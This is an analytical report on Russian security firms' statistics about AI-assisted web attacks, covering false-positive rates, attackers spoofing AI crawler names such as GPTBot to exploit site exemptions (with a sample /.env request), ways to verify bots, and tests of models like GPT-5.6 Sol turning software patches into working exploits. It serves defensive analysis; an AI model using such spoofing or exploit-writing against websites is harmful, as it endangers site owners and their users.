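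Small error rates have such a large effect in this example because real AI events are rare. In the starting quarter, 55% of the events labelled AI really were AI, but after the rise in wrong labels, only 11% were. *AI Security 2026* (2026), a report by the British security company Sophos, describes the same problem in attack detection generally and credits Stefan Axelsson with working out the mathematics. According to Sophos, close to one in ten billion raw events remains critical after human review. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless events would raise about ten million false alarms for every real threat.

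The 5.6% was probably the share of exploitation attempts among AI-marked events, not AI's share of all threats. Even so, wrong labels could explain the whole rise of about 1.5 million in AI-marked exploitation attempts. This would require mislabelling about 1.3% of the third quarter's estimated 114 million events, or a smaller share if the total was higher. One busy scanner using an AI service's name could produce that many events.

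The broader rise, from 19 to 31 million AI-marked events, is harder to attribute to wrong labels. About 12 million events would have to be mislabeled, up to a tenth of everything the firewall recorded. A large wave of scanning under false names could produce that many, but one or two busy scanners are less likely to have done so.

The last column of the table shows the opposite error. Attackers use AI five times as much as in the starting quarter, but most of them now work through software that shows none of the markers, so the firewall detects 12% of AI events instead of 60%. The reported share stays at 1.1%, and a reader would conclude that nothing had changed, even though 1.32 million AI events went uncounted.

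Sophos thinks the industry is more likely to undercount AI-assisted attacks than to overcount them. It reports that in many incidents AI assistance is "invisible in telemetry" (the data its products collect), and that the true number is probably higher than any security company can directly show. Sophos has data from more than 625,000 customers, including from inside their computers and networks, which a website firewall can't monitor. Even so, it could document its clearest case only because the attacker had left the development files on a device that its analysts could examine. Sophos also sells protection against these attacks, so it benefits if customers believe they are more common than the data shows. But its reasoning is sound, because an attacker can use AI to write a tool without leaving any sign of it in the tool's traffic.

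Both errors can occur in the same quarter, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Positive Technologies could measure them by testing its firewall with known AI agents and ordinary scanners, then publishing how many of each the markers labelled as AI.

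## Attack traffic that pretends to come from AI services

In August 2026, the month in which Positive Technologies' count of AI-marked events jumped, attackers began putting the names of AI services on hostile requests to Russian websites. Security researchers call this spoofing, and it takes one line of text. A program searching the bookshop's server for passwords could send:

```
GET /.env
User-Agent: GPTBot
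```

The first line requests a file in which many web applications keep their database passwords. The second names OpenAI's crawler, which has no use for that file. A firewall that treats the name as a sign of AI will log the request as an AI event.

### Solar's finding

Most of the Russian evidence comes from Solar, which runs its own firewall service. Its analysts have followed the same group of web applications since January 2024, so new customers can't raise the count. CNews reports that these applications belong to several dozen companies.

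The analysts first saw hostile requests using the name DeepSeekBot on 12 August 2026. From 27 August they also saw hostile requests using the names ChatGPT-User, Perplexity-User, Claude-User and GrokBot. According to Solar's announcement, which CNews published, they saw none of these in June or July, although attackers were scanning websites on a large scale in both months. The analysis ended in August, so it covers at most 20 days of the DeepSeekBot requests and five days of the others.

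Solar classed 53% of the spoofed requests as DNS rebinding, which exploits the system that translates website names into network addresses. Suppose the bookshop lets publishers submit a link to a cover picture, which its server then downloads. The server first checks that the link leads to an outside computer. The attacker, who owns the name in the link, then changes the address behind it, so the server contacts a machine inside the bookshop's network. Another 12% of the requests were attempts to make the server leak data, and about 4% were path traversal. The remaining 31% were a mix of other types, including SQL injection, which ranked tenth and last.

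Solar called the names false because the requests were hostile, and its announcement doesn't mention checking the senders' addresses. Its conclusion is still probably right. Four names that first appeared on the same day suggest one program working through a list, and it would be strange for four AI services to start attacking Russian companies at once. A bigger weakness is that Solar gave only percentages, so the 53% could be half of a few hundred requests or of several million.

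### StormWall's finding

StormWall, another Russian company, found false AI names in denial-of-service attacks, in which many computers send a website so many requests that it slows down or stops responding. CNews' *На Россию обрушились DDoS-атаки с участием ботов, маскирующихся под ИИ-трафик* (2026) reports that the company first saw such attacks on Russian businesses in September and October 2026, after they had occurred in other countries. Media platforms received 32% of the September attacks, online shops 26%, banks 17% and telecoms companies 14%.

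The fake bots used names such as GPTBot and ChatGPT-User, nearly always with the current version number. Many of them went to a site's APIs, the addresses through which programs exchange data with it, whereas real AI crawlers visit pages such as product descriptions.

StormWall said these attacks were still fairly few but increasing daily. It forecast that 5–10% of bot traffic in Russia would pose as AI traffic by the end of 2026. Its chief executive, Ramil Khantimirov, said AI makes attacks more sophisticated and harder to detect. But attackers don't need AI to copy an AI service's name into the User-Agent line, and StormWall described no other sign that they had used it.

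### Why sites let these requests in

Many website owners want AI services to visit their sites. Alexey Pashkov, who heads Solar's firewall business, said that owners see a request from an AI assistant as a possible sale because people increasingly use assistants to look for goods and services. According to StormWall, attackers most often chose media outlets and shops that had opened their sites to AI bots to appear in chatbots' answers. Blocking the bots can reduce a site's traffic. The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) cites research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

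The risk comes from the exemptions that sites give AI services. Suppose the bookshop limits each visitor to 60 pages a minute and shows a puzzle to anything that looks automated. ChatGPT-User, which fetches a page when somebody asks ChatGPT a question, might fail the puzzle, so the administrator exempts every request with that name from both checks. An attacker who uses the name gets the same exemption and can scan the site or flood its search page at full speed. The rules against SQL injection may still apply, depending on how the administrator wrote the exemption. If it also switches those rules off, attacks under that name will produce no triggers.

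DataDome (2026), which sells bot protection, visited about 700,000 websites under a false ChatGPT-style name, and 79.7% of them neither blocked nor challenged it. Some of those sites would have let in any visitor, so the test doesn't show how many give AI services special treatment.

### How a site can check a name

The most practical check is to compare the sender's network address with a list that the AI company publishes. OpenAI has separate lists for GPTBot and ChatGPT-User, so a site needs to check the one that matches the name in the request. GreyNoise (2026), a security company that monitors scanning across the internet, applied this check to requests that used six AI crawler names but came from the same software. None of the 824 addresses they came from was on the lists of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Perplexity. The fake ClaudeBot requests carried exactly the same identifying text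 as Anthropic's real ones, so nobody could have told them apart by name. Thousands of other ClaudeBot sessions did come from Anthropic's published addresses.

GreyNoise also found that Anthropic's real crawler requested robots.txt, the file in which a site states its rules for crawlers, more often than anything else. The software behind the six false names never requested it under any of them. The lack of a robots.txt request is weaker evidence that traffic labelled ChatGPT-User is fake, because OpenAI says, according to PPC Land, that the file may not apply to visits started by a user.

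Address lists go out of date. In August 2026 Apple added 4,656 addresses to the list for its crawler without announcing the change, according to PPC Land, and sites still using the old version were missing two thirds of the addresses on the new one. Those sites would treat many of Apple's real requests as spoofed. Google now updates its lists daily.

A server can use a reverse lookup to check a sender without keeping a list of addresses. It looks up the name registered for the sender's address and checks that the name belongs to the AI company's domain. It then checks that the name leads back to the same address. The second step is necessary because whoever controls an address can register almost any name for it, but only the AI company can make a name in its own domain point to that address.

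Both methods work only if the service uses addresses it controls, and some AI agents don't. In the tests described in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, the cloud versions of the agents BrowserUse and Skyvern reached the decoy sites through household internet connections on 35 and 34 different networks, respectively.

Signed requests work from any address. The main system for them is Web Bot Auth, and Akamai, which delivers and protects websites, divides the process into three steps:

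1. The AI company creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the other in a directory.
2. Its software uses the private key to compute a signature for each request and adds it to the request.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches.

An attacker can copy an AI service's name but can't produce a valid signature without the private key. The signature can also cover the website's name and an expiry time, which limits the use of a copied signature. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* extends the system to agents that work for individual users. The platform that runs the agent signs on their behalf.

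A valid signature identifies the sender but doesn't prove that a language model took part. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary scripted program can also use an authenticated agent identity.

### How far signing had spread by late 2026

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025. By that November, Known Agents, a service that tracks automated web traffic, reported in *AI & Bot Traffic Trends* (2025) that many AI agents were adopting it and gave ChatGPT-User as an example of an agent whose visits it could verify. However, DataDome reported in February 2026 that 80% of AI agents did not identify themselves properly by any of the three methods and relied on the User-Agent line.

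The technical standard was also unfinished. In March 2026, Google called its own use of signing experimental. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) set out a draft in June on behalf of Cloudflare and Google. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, accepted it as a working-group document on 1 September (IETF, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, 2026). This made it an official draft that the group can still change.

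specification.website's *Web Bot Auth* refers to a growing list of major crawlers that sign their requests. PPC Land judged at the end of August that few AI companies had adopted signing and that address lists remained the practical method for most sites. Neither gives the share of AI requests that carry a signature. A missing signature was therefore weak evidence of spoofing in the period that Positive Technologies studied, because many genuine AI services did not sign.

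### Whether false names explain the August jump

If Positive Technologies treats an AI service's name as an AI marker, spoofing would have raised its count even if attackers used no more AI than before. The timing fits, since Antipov (2026) reported on 15 August, in *Выдает себя за ChatGPT, а сам ищет пароли на вашем сайте*, that Known Agents had seen a sharp rise in forged bot names at the start of the month. The most common forged name at times approached 1.4% of all the traffic Known Agents monitored. Known Agents calls a name forged only if the sender fails the identity check for that bot, which is a stricter test than the one Solar described.

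The six false names GreyNoise recorded appeared between 28 July and 23 August, almost all of them in August, and the last day was the busiest. Solar's first sighting, on 12 August, falls in the same period. These may not be three separate developments, because Known Agents and GreyNoise both saw senders searching for files that contain passwords and access keys, and may have recorded parts of the same campaign.

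A single campaign could be large enough to affect Positive Technologies' count. GreyNoise recorded 263,849 sessions from one campaign under the name Google-Extended alone. No real crawler uses that name; site owners only put it in robots.txt to keep their pages out of AI training. The same software also posed as ordinary browsers, and in total it sent millions of requests for passwords and keys. By the estimates given earlier, Positive Technologies' firewall recorded about 11 million more AI-marked events in August than in July. A few campaigns of this size could account for the increase, but GreyNoise did not say how much of the traffic went to Russian websites.

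Growth in genuine AI traffic is too small to be the main cause of the rise in AI-marked events. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) found that traffic from AI agents grew by 27% in August on the websites the company protects, whereas AI-marked events at Positive Technologies reached 3.8 times their July level.

Spoofed traffic may not explain the rise that Positive Technologies reported. Solar and Positive Technologies have different customers, and without volumes from Solar nobody can tell whether the spoofing it saw was large enough to affect the figure. Positive Technologies may also ignore the AI service names that traffic claims, or already exclude traffic that fails an address check.

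Positive Technologies' markers must also detect something other than the spoofing that Solar described. Positive Technologies recorded about 19 million AI-marked events between April and June, but in June Solar saw none of the five false names it later reported. Some of the 19 million events could be real crawlers that triggered crude detection rules. Others could have used false names that Solar's customers didn't encounter, since spoofing was common elsewhere well before August. DataDome reported 7.9 million forged ChatGPT-User requests and 16.4 million forged Meta crawler requests in early 2026. An earlier two-week HUMAN Security study of 16 AI crawlers found that 5.7% of the traffic using their names was spoofed.

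September's figures also fit poorly with the spoofing explanation. If spoofing caused the whole August increase and began on 12 August, it added about 560,000 events a day for the rest of the month. In September, AI-marked events exceeded July's daily rate by only about 260,000, so spoofing would have had to fall by more than half just after Solar saw four new names appear. If it began on 1 August, as Known Agents' data would allow, the fall would be smaller, from about 360,000 events a day to 260,000. Either drop is possible, because scanning campaigns can stop suddenly. StormWall saw its spoofed attacks grow during the autumn, but a flood of otherwise normal requests may set off few of the rules that produce triggers.

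The types of attack differ even more. SQL injection caused 59% of the triggers in Positive Technologies' breakdown, and path traversal caused 24%. In Solar's spoofed traffic, path traversal was about 4% and SQL injection ranked below it. The two firewalls may classify some requests differently, but probably not enough to explain the difference. The kind of spoofing Solar saw is therefore a poor explanation for the 1.7 million exploitation attempts. It could more easily account for part of the other 29 million AI-marked events, especially if Positive Technologies' firewall counts a search for password files as scanning.

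Positive Technologies could settle the matter by dividing each day's AI-marked events into three groups:

| Why the firewall applied the AI label | Result of the address check | What the event probably was |
|---|---|---|
| The request named an AI service | The address belongs to that service | A real crawler or a user's assistant |
| The request named an AI service | The address does not belong to it | Spoofing, with or without AI behind it |
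| Another marker, with no AI service named | Not applicable | An AI tool, if the marker is reliable |

If spoofing caused the jump, most of August's 11 million extra events would be in the second row. If attackers had switched to AI tools that don't name an AI service, the increase would be in the third row. The company can work out these totals only if it kept the name and address from each request.

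## Counts by other Russian security companies

Five other Russian companies have published counts that can be compared with Positive Technologies' figures. Solar, WMX and BI.ZONE sell web application firewalls, while Curator and Servicepipe specialise in filtering out malicious bots and denial-of-service attacks. None of them separated requests made with AI from others in the counts below, though most gave AI as a reason for a rise.

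| Company | Sample | Unit | Main result | How AI comes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | The same web applications of several dozen companies since January 2024 | Web attacks, meaning firewall events | 417 million in July 2026, then a sharp fall | Offered as the cause |
| Curator | Sites that use its bot filter | Blocked requests from malicious bots | About 1.8 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026 | Offered as the cause of a rise reported in December |
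| Servicepipe | 221 companies in 23 industries | Share of malicious bot requests | 16.29% were vulnerability scanning in the third quarter of 2026 | Not measured |
| WMX | Customers of its firewall | Web attacks blocked | 849.7 million in the first half of 2026 | Offered as one cause among several |
| BI.ZONE | Customers of its firewall | Share of malicious requests | Reconnaissance rose from 6.8% to 38.65% by the first half of 2025 | Offered as the cause of the first part of the rise |

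### Solar's record July

Solar counted 284 million web attacks in May 2026, 317 million in June and 417 million in July, according to CNews. July's figure was the highest since the company began following its fixed sample. CNews' *Solar WAF* (2026) explains that Solar counts an event each time its protection is triggered, not each time an attack succeeds, so its unit is close to the one Positive Technologies uses. Scanning made up 93% of July's total, leaving about 29 million other events.

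Solar reported 274 million attacks for July 2025 and described this as 41% less than in July 2026, but it is 34% less than the July 2026 total of 417 million. The difference is too large to be due to rounding, so either the percentage or one of the totals is wrong.

Solar dated the start of the rise to May, when attacks were 64% above April's level. April's total was therefore about 173 million, well below the monthly average for 2025. Solar reported 3.3 billion events for that year, or about 275 million a month, according to CNews' *число веб-атак в 2025 году на веб-порталы ведущих российских компаний выросло* (2026). Of the three months from May to July 2026, only July was far above that average, at 52%, while May was 3% above it and June 15%.

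The annual total may cover a different set of websites from the fixed sample. It rose 89% in 2025 while the average per company rose 60%, which implies that the number of companies grew by nearly a fifth. But the fixed sample's 274 million in July 2025 is close to the monthly average from the annual total, so the two groups are probably similar in size.

If they are, transport and logistics companies account for all of July's rise above the 2025 monthly average. They received 71% of July's attacks, or about 296 million, compared with 47% of the 2025 total, or about 129 million a month. Attacks on all other industries fell from an average of about 146 million a month in 2025 to about 121 million in July. The surge in transport also seems to have been brief. Transport is not among the five industries where Solar recorded the most growth in attacks between January and October 2026, and attacks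 on the fifth-ranked industry grew by only 8%.

Solar's Alexey Pashkov described the wave from May to July as a large reconnaissance operation. He attributed it to AI, which he said lets less skilled attackers scan websites and get far more results for each hour of work. His explanation is reasonable, but Solar published no measurement of AI use to support it. If AI had made scanning easier for attackers in general, the increase should have appeared in many industries. A rise confined to transport looks more like a campaign against a few large companies, which attackers could have run with or without AI.

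### Solar's August fall and Positive Technologies' August peak

Pashkov also said that attacks fell sharply in August, the month when AI-marked events at Positive Technologies peaked. By the estimate given earlier, Positive Technologies recorded about 11 million more AI-marked events in August than in July, which is less than 3% of Solar's July total. A much larger fall in scanning could therefore have hidden an increase of the same size among Solar's customers.

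The quarterly totals are compatible too. Solar's figures for April, May and June add up to about 774 million. For the third quarter to match that, August and September would have needed about 357 million together, or roughly 179 million each, which is close to April's level. Solar's third-quarter total could therefore have equalled its second-quarter total even if the monthly count fell by more than half after July. That would be close to the 12% rise in all events that Positive Technologies reported over the same period.

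The companies' explanations are harder to reconcile than their totals. Solar says AI caused a wave of scanning that peaked in July, but Positive Technologies recorded its fewest AI-marked events of the quarter that month. If AI tools did cause the wave, they either didn't scan Positive Technologies' customers or showed none of the signs that its firewall treats as markers of AI.

Pashkov suggested that hackers may have moved in August from mass scanning to the more laborious work of exploiting the weaknesses they had found. This only partly fits Positive Technologies' data. Exploitation attempts grew much faster than other AI-marked events, but there were only about 1.7 million in the whole quarter. Even if all of them had come in August, they would have made up about 15% of that month's increase. Scanning for flaws in React and Next.js also continued to grow among Positive Technologies'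 customers in August and September, so there is little sign that attackers were giving up scanning there.

The most likely explanation is that the companies have different customers. When one industry receives 71% of the attacks, the end of a single campaign can lower the total even if attacks on other industries don't fall. The mix was different again at BI.ZONE, where IT and telecoms companies received 75% of web attacks on customers in the first half of 2026, according to CNews' *75% веб-атак в первом полугодии 2026 года пришлись на ИТ и телеком* (2026). Positive Technologies could test this explanation by checking whether attacks on its transport customers fell in August. False AI names, which CNews says Solar first saw that month, may also have contributed to the peak in AI-marked events without adding much to Solar's total.

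A count of serious attacks would better show whether hackers had moved on to exploitation. One such figure, usually credited to Solar, is 24.7 million high-severity attacks on Russian companies' web resources between January and September 2026, up from 12.1 million a year earlier. The sourcing is weak, because the figure appears in a short repost on mirtesen.ru that doesn't name Solar, and no release from Solar has been found. The repost gives the increase as 108%, although the two totals imply about 104%.

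If the figure is genuine and covers the same websites, the 24.7 million high-severity attacks in nine months were equal to only about 2% of the 1.19 billion attacks that Solar recorded from April to July alone. A doubling over the year would still matter, because these attacks are the most likely to do harm. Without monthly figures, however, the doubling doesn't show whether exploitation increased in August.

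### Curator's total and its two opposite trends

Curator counts the requests that its bot filter blocks. Qrator Labs publishes the same data in English, so its figures don't independently confirm Curator's. Qrator Labs' second-quarter report and CNews' *DDoS-атаки все чаще направлены на медиа и блогеров* (2026) both give 2.09 million devices for the largest network of infected machines and 12 attacks of more than a terabit per second.

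Curator reported blocking an average of 2.5 billion malicious bot requests a month in the first quarter of 2026, 40% more than a year earlier, according to CNews' *Четыре терабитные DDoS-атаки и выросший в 10 раз ботнет* (2026). Qrator Labs' *Q2 2026 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents* (2026) reported that the average fell by 27.8%, to 1.8 billion, in the second quarter. In November, Curator said the third-quarter average was also about 1.8 billion, according to CNews' *В преддверии «Черной пятницы» активность вредоносных ботов выросла на 20%* (2026).

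In December the reported trend reversed. Izvestia reported that Curator had blocked 18 billion requests in three quarters, and Klerk.ru, retelling the story, wrote that the monthly average had risen from 1.8 billion at the start of the year to 2.5 billion in July to September. The table compares the two versions. Klerk.ru gives no second-quarter figure, so the one in the last column is calculated from the 18 billion total.

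| Average per month | Curator's quarterly reports | Klerk.ru's version |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 2.5 billion | 1.8 billion |
| April to June | 1.8 billion | 1.7 billion (implied) |
| July to September | 1.8 billion | 2.5 billion |
| Total for nine months | 18.3 billion | 18 billion |

Both versions fit a total of about 18 billion because they use almost the same three numbers in opposite orders, so the total can't show which is right. The quarterly reports are much better evidence because Curator published each one soon after the quarter ended, and the April and July reports appeared months before anyone had reason to compare them with a figure for September.

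CNews reported the December story slightly differently, giving 2.5 billion as the figure for September alone. That could be true if July and August averaged about 1.45 billion, which would keep the quarter's monthly average at 1.8 billion. But the same article puts the start of 2026 at about 1.8 billion a month, which is hard to reconcile with a first-quarter average of 2.5 billion. January could have been quiet, with February and March far above the average, but comparing January with September would then be a poor guide to the year as a whole.

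Curator's forecast also fits the quarterly reports better. Its chief executive, Dmitry Tkachev, expected 23–25 billion malicious bot requests in 2026. With 18 billion already counted, that leaves 5–7 billion for the last three months, or about 1.7–2.3 billion a month. Both 1.8 billion a month and a level 20% higher, the increase Curator reported at the start of the November sales, fall in that range. If the company had been blocking 2.5 billion a month since July, continuing at that rate would have brought the year's total to 25.5 billion, above the top of its forecast.

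Whichever order is correct, Curator's bot counts were not unusually high in 2026. The nine-month average was 2.0 billion a month. CNews' *Curator подводит итоги 2025 года* gives a slightly higher average of 2.1 billion for 2025. The 2024 average was 1.69 billion. At 2.1 billion a month, the 2025 total would have been about 25.2 billion, so even the top of Tkachev's forecast implies no growth in 2026.

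Individual attacks strongly affect these totals. Two attacks that each lasted about a month caused peaks in the second and fourth quarters of 2025, according to Qrator Labs' *Q1 2026 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents statistics and overview* (2026). By July 2026 the company had seen no attack as long that year. The slightly lower average in 2026 may therefore mean only that two large attackers stopped.

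According to CNews, Curator's analysts said the main reason for the growth in bot traffic was the development of neural networks, the technology behind language models. Curator's quarterly reports show no growth between the first quarter and the third, so the rise the analysts attributed to AI may not have happened. The December stories also presented Curator's figures as support for Positive Technologies' study, but a flat count neither supports nor contradicts it.

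### Why counts of bots say little about hacking

Qrator Labs defines a bad bot as an automated system that poses as a real user, typically to copy data, inflate a site's statistics or try stolen passwords. Most of the bots in Curator's count are not used to break into anything. A rival's program that copied every price overnight from the bookshop in the earlier examples would be counted, possibly thousands of times, while one carefully written SQL injection would barely affect the total.

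Servicepipe's study of the third quarter of 2026 covered web requests to 221 companies in 23 industries, according to CNews. Copying data such as prices, news and timetables made up 81.69% of malicious bot requests, and automated searches for vulnerabilities made up 16.29%. The remaining 2% included password guessing and programs that make a site send floods of text messages. Daniil Shcherbakov, Servicepipe's deputy chief executive, called data copying a neutral tool whose danger depends on its purpose and how it is done.

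If Curator's customers saw a similar mix, vulnerability scanning could double while total bot requests rose by only 16%. A 65% rise in just the scanning that carries AI markers would probably not show up in that total, so Curator's flat total doesn't rule out the growth that Positive Technologies reported.

The mix of attacks also varies widely between industries. In Servicepipe's data, vulnerability scanning was the main threat in tourism, password guessing was the main threat in hotels and restaurants, and scanning and data copying were about equally common in online retail. Two security companies with different customers could therefore record quite different trends even if their firewalls used identical rules.

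Both companies also publish figures for a category that sounds similar to AI traffic. Servicepipe classed 20.88% of malicious bot traffic as advanced bots, which imitate mouse movements, pause between requests and connect through home internet providers. Curator reported that "smart" bots, which recognise anti-bot checks and try to evade them, made up 0.28% of its malicious bot traffic in the first quarter, 0.57% in the second and about 0.5% in the third. Based on the monthly averages, that is about 7 million, 10 million and 9 million requests a month. Curator's nearest equivalent to AI traffic stayed roughly level between the second and third quarters, while Positive Technologies' AI-marked events grew by 65%.

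Neither category measures AI use, because ordinary scripts can behave in these ways too. Servicepipe's share is about 40 times Curator's, which suggests that the two companies define sophisticated bots very differently.

Estimates of how much web traffic comes from bots differ almost as widely. F6, another Russian security company, put the share at 41% on the sites it protected in 2025, up from 39% in 2024 and 30% in 2023, according to CNews' *F6* (2026). KillBot, which sells bot detection, estimated that bots made a third of visits to Russian websites in 2025 and up to half on some sites in 2026, CNews reported. Curator put the share at 1.56% in the second quarter of 2026. Part of the gap arises because Curator's customers choose which pages its filter covers, so the company may miss much of the bot traffic to a site. The differences are too large for comparisons between companies to be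 useful, and changes within one company's data are informative only if its customers and definitions stay the same.

### WMX's half-year total

WMX's count is closer to the subject because it comes from a web application firewall. The firewall blocked 849.7 million attacks in the first half of 2026, 27% more than a year earlier, according to *Кибератаки на онлайн-ресурсы российских компаний в 1 полугодии 2026 года* (2026), a joint report by WMX and Servicepipe. But the total for the first half of 2025 was 616.2 million, so the increase was actually 38%. The report's percentages match the increase divided by the 2026 figure instead of the 2025 one. The same mistake turned a 55% rise in the second quarter into 35%.

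The year-on-year rise in the second quarter looks large partly because the same quarter of 2025 was quiet. WMX's count rose by only 6% between the first and second quarters of 2026, from 412 million to 437 million. Solar's count of attacks, by contrast, grew by more than 80% between April and June. WMX may have seen a smaller rise over the same months, but it gives no monthly figures.

The report doesn't give the number of websites the firewall protected each year, so some of the growth may come from new customers. The breakdown by type is more useful, because new customers would tend to raise every type together. Scanning more than doubled in a year, while attempts to run the attacker's own code on a server rose 40% and injection attacks rose by about a quarter. Scanning grew faster than the attacks that can follow it, as one would expect if automated tools had become cheaper or easier to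 use.

WMX and Servicepipe list AI assistants and agents as one reason for the growth in automation. They also list ready-made collections of attack code, criminal services that rent out ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), and the growing number of web portals and APIs to search. Their report doesn't estimate how much each cause contributed, and it covers a period ending in June, before the rise that Positive Technologies reported.

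### BI.ZONE's earlier fivefold rise

BI.ZONE, which Vedomosti quoted as confirming the trend in AI attacks, had reported a year earlier that reconnaissance's share of malicious requests had risen fivefold. Reconnaissance made up 38.65% of the malicious requests its firewall recorded in the first half of 2025, up from 6.8%, according to CNews' *39% всех вредоносных действий были связаны с киберразведкой*. The term means gathering information about a site's weaknesses, which is largely what Solar calls scanning.

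In the first of two steps, the share grew from 6.8% to 22% by the second half of 2024, www1.ru reported. BI.ZONE's experts attributed that increase to AI tools that let people without deep technical knowledge carry out reconnaissance. They inferred this because the share had grown and such tools had become available, but the figures did not show whether any request was made with AI.

When the share rose again, to 38.65%, BI.ZONE did not mention AI in its release. It described reconnaissance as a separate trade in which some criminals collect information about vulnerable systems and sell it to others. Dmitry Tsarev, who heads BI.ZONE's cloud security business, said that reconnaissance "is not yet an attack". Within a year, the company had explained two stages of the same trend differently, and its data couldn't show which explanation was better.

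Like Positive Technologies' 1.1% and 5.6%, the figures behind this fivefold rise are shares, so the rise could reflect more reconnaissance, fewer other malicious requests, or both. Suppose the firewall initially recorded 1,000 malicious requests, including 68 for reconnaissance. If the other 932 stayed the same, reconnaissance would have to rise more than eightfold, to about 587 requests, to make up 38.65% of the total. If reconnaissance stayed at 68, the other requests would have to fall to about 108. The actual change was probably between these extremes. The share of attempts to run code on a server, for example, fell from 42.4% to 29.7%, which BI.ZONE suggested might be due to better filters and repairs to popular website software.

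BI.ZONE attributed a rise in scanning to AI without measuring AI use, and Solar did the same in 2026. BI.ZONE's explanation may still be right, because scanning is repetitive work that language models can help automate, and the models were far more capable by 2026 than in 2024. Positive Technologies at least claims to have looked for signs of AI in individual requests, which makes its study the most direct evidence among these Russian counts, even though it hasn't disclosed the signs.

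### The commercial interest of those who count

Every company in this comparison sells protection against the traffic it counts. Solar ended its release on 2025 by recommending that companies install a web application firewall, which Solar provides. WMX and Servicepipe concluded in their report that ordinary website protection was no longer enough and that customers needed a combination of firewalls, bot filters and denial-of-service defences, which the two companies sell. AI strengthens the sales argument because a new kind of attacker gives customers a reason to replace old defences.

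This interest can influence what a company publishes and how the company explains it, though it is unlikely to lead to invented numbers. Solar's December release led with the mining industry, where attacks had grown by 821% in September and 746% in October compared with a year earlier. Growth rates this high can easily occur when an industry had few attacks the year before, and a company that protects many industries can nearly always find one where attacks have risen sharply.

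Solar's account of the summer has a similar weakness. It blamed AI for the rise in attacks up to July, and suggested that the fall in August might mean hackers had moved on to more serious attacks. Either explanation would give customers a reason to buy protection. Both may be right, but Solar did not say what result would have counted against them.

If Solar, WMX and Positive Technologies all measured a rise in the same way, that would be good evidence, because their traffic data are independent to the extent that their customers differ. Their agreement that AI is the cause is weaker evidence, because the companies all benefit from that explanation and read each other's announcements.

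The companies can reply that only they see the traffic. Most web requests are encrypted, so the telecoms operators that carry them can't read them, but the website's server and the firewall in front of it can. A website owner sees attacks on only one site and has little reason to publish them. Researchers can set up decoy websites, but these have no real customers and may attract different attackers. A company that filters traffic for hundreds of websites has information that nobody outside the industry can collect, and ignoring it would leave very little to study.

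The companies have also published results that don't help their sales. Curator reported that bot requests fell by more than a quarter and then stayed flat over the summer, and Solar reported that attacks dropped after its record month. Some of the companies' arithmetic mistakes also understate the threat. WMX and Servicepipe understated the growth in attacks by 11 percentage points, and the fivefold rise reported in Vedomosti was probably an eightfold rise in exploitation attempts. These mistakes look more like carelessness with percentages than an attempt to frighten customers.

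The companies' traffic totals are therefore worth taking seriously, especially where the sample is fixed, but their statements about AI are best treated as hypotheses until they publish a method. Solar and Positive Technologies could each apply their rules to the same anonymised firewall logs and have a university check the results. This would show how many requests both companies attribute to AI and how many only one does.

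## What language models add to an attack on a website

Someone attacking a website usually chooses targets, scans them, finds a weakness and exploits it. Scanners automated much of this work long ago, so the fair comparison is between an attacker with a language model and one with a good scanner.

### What scanners could already do

| Stage | What ordinary tools do | What a language model can change |
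|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | List the sites that run a given program | Read about each company and judge which are worth the effort |
| Scanning | Run a fixed list of checks very fast and very cheaply | Adjust the checks and sort the results |
| Finding a weakness | Match software versions against lists of known flaws | Look for flaws that are on no list, including in a site's own code |
| Exploiting it | Run ready-made attacks on common flaws | Write an attack for a new flaw and correct it when it fails |

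An attacker who scans the internet for sites running old shop software will find the bookshop without choosing it. A language model helps more when the attacker wants a particular kind of victim, because finding those victims requires reading sites, which the model can do.

A model adds least to scanning. A scanner can send the bookshop a thousand requests a minute for the price of a rented server, whereas a model needs seconds to read each reply, and its user pays for all the text it reads and writes. It makes more sense to have the model start an ordinary scanner and go through the results, which mostly saves the attacker time and training. Igor Bederov, a Russian specialist in technology crime, told Kommersant (*Баги от ума*, 2026) that AI assistants speed up routine steps such as scanning and reading code, and so lower the skill needed to start.

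The change is larger when the flaw is not yet on a list of known flaws. Wordfence, which protects sites built with the publishing program WordPress, pays researchers who report flaws in WordPress software, and in late November 2025 it began asking them whether they had used AI. According to Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026), the share who said yes rose from 16% in the first full week to about 66% by April. The researchers may have found some of those flaws without AI, but they evidently think the tools are worth using.

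Models still miss flaws. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test on phpIPAM, a web application for managing network addresses. The flaw in the test had not been made public, so no model could repeat a published description. Semgrep, a conventional program that checks source code, missed it, as did Strix, an AI tool that worked on its own for almost 12 hours. According to PentesterLab, a team that built its own AI bug hunter put most of its work into the software around the model, for example to keep it logged in and to check its findings.

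In the last stage, the main change is speed. Developers of open-source programs often publish the repair for a flaw before users receive the update, and anyone who studies the repair can work out what was wrong. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned such repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, reports in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a repair that was less than an hour old when the test began and had a working attack five hours after the repair appeared. Users got the update four days later.

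Neither of those targets was a website, but much website software is also open source, and the bookshop's owner might take weeks to install an update. That delay would be more dangerous if attacks came sooner after a repair was released.

Most of the triggers in Antipov's breakdown of Positive Technologies' data came from SQL injection and path traversal, which ordinary tools automated long ago. A surge in such attacks requires no new ability and could come from more people running them with a model's help, or from the same people running more of them.

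### Tests of the strongest closed models

The strongest models are closed, so people can use them only through the developer's service. Of the published tests, CVE-Bench most closely resembles an attack on a website. It contains 40 real flaws in web applications, including online shops and content-management systems, each in an isolated copy of the software. OpenAI tested the GPT-5.6 models on 34 of them for the system card, the report on safety tests that accompanies a release. The models received a general task without the source code or a description of the flaw, and had to probe the application remotely, as an outside attacker would.

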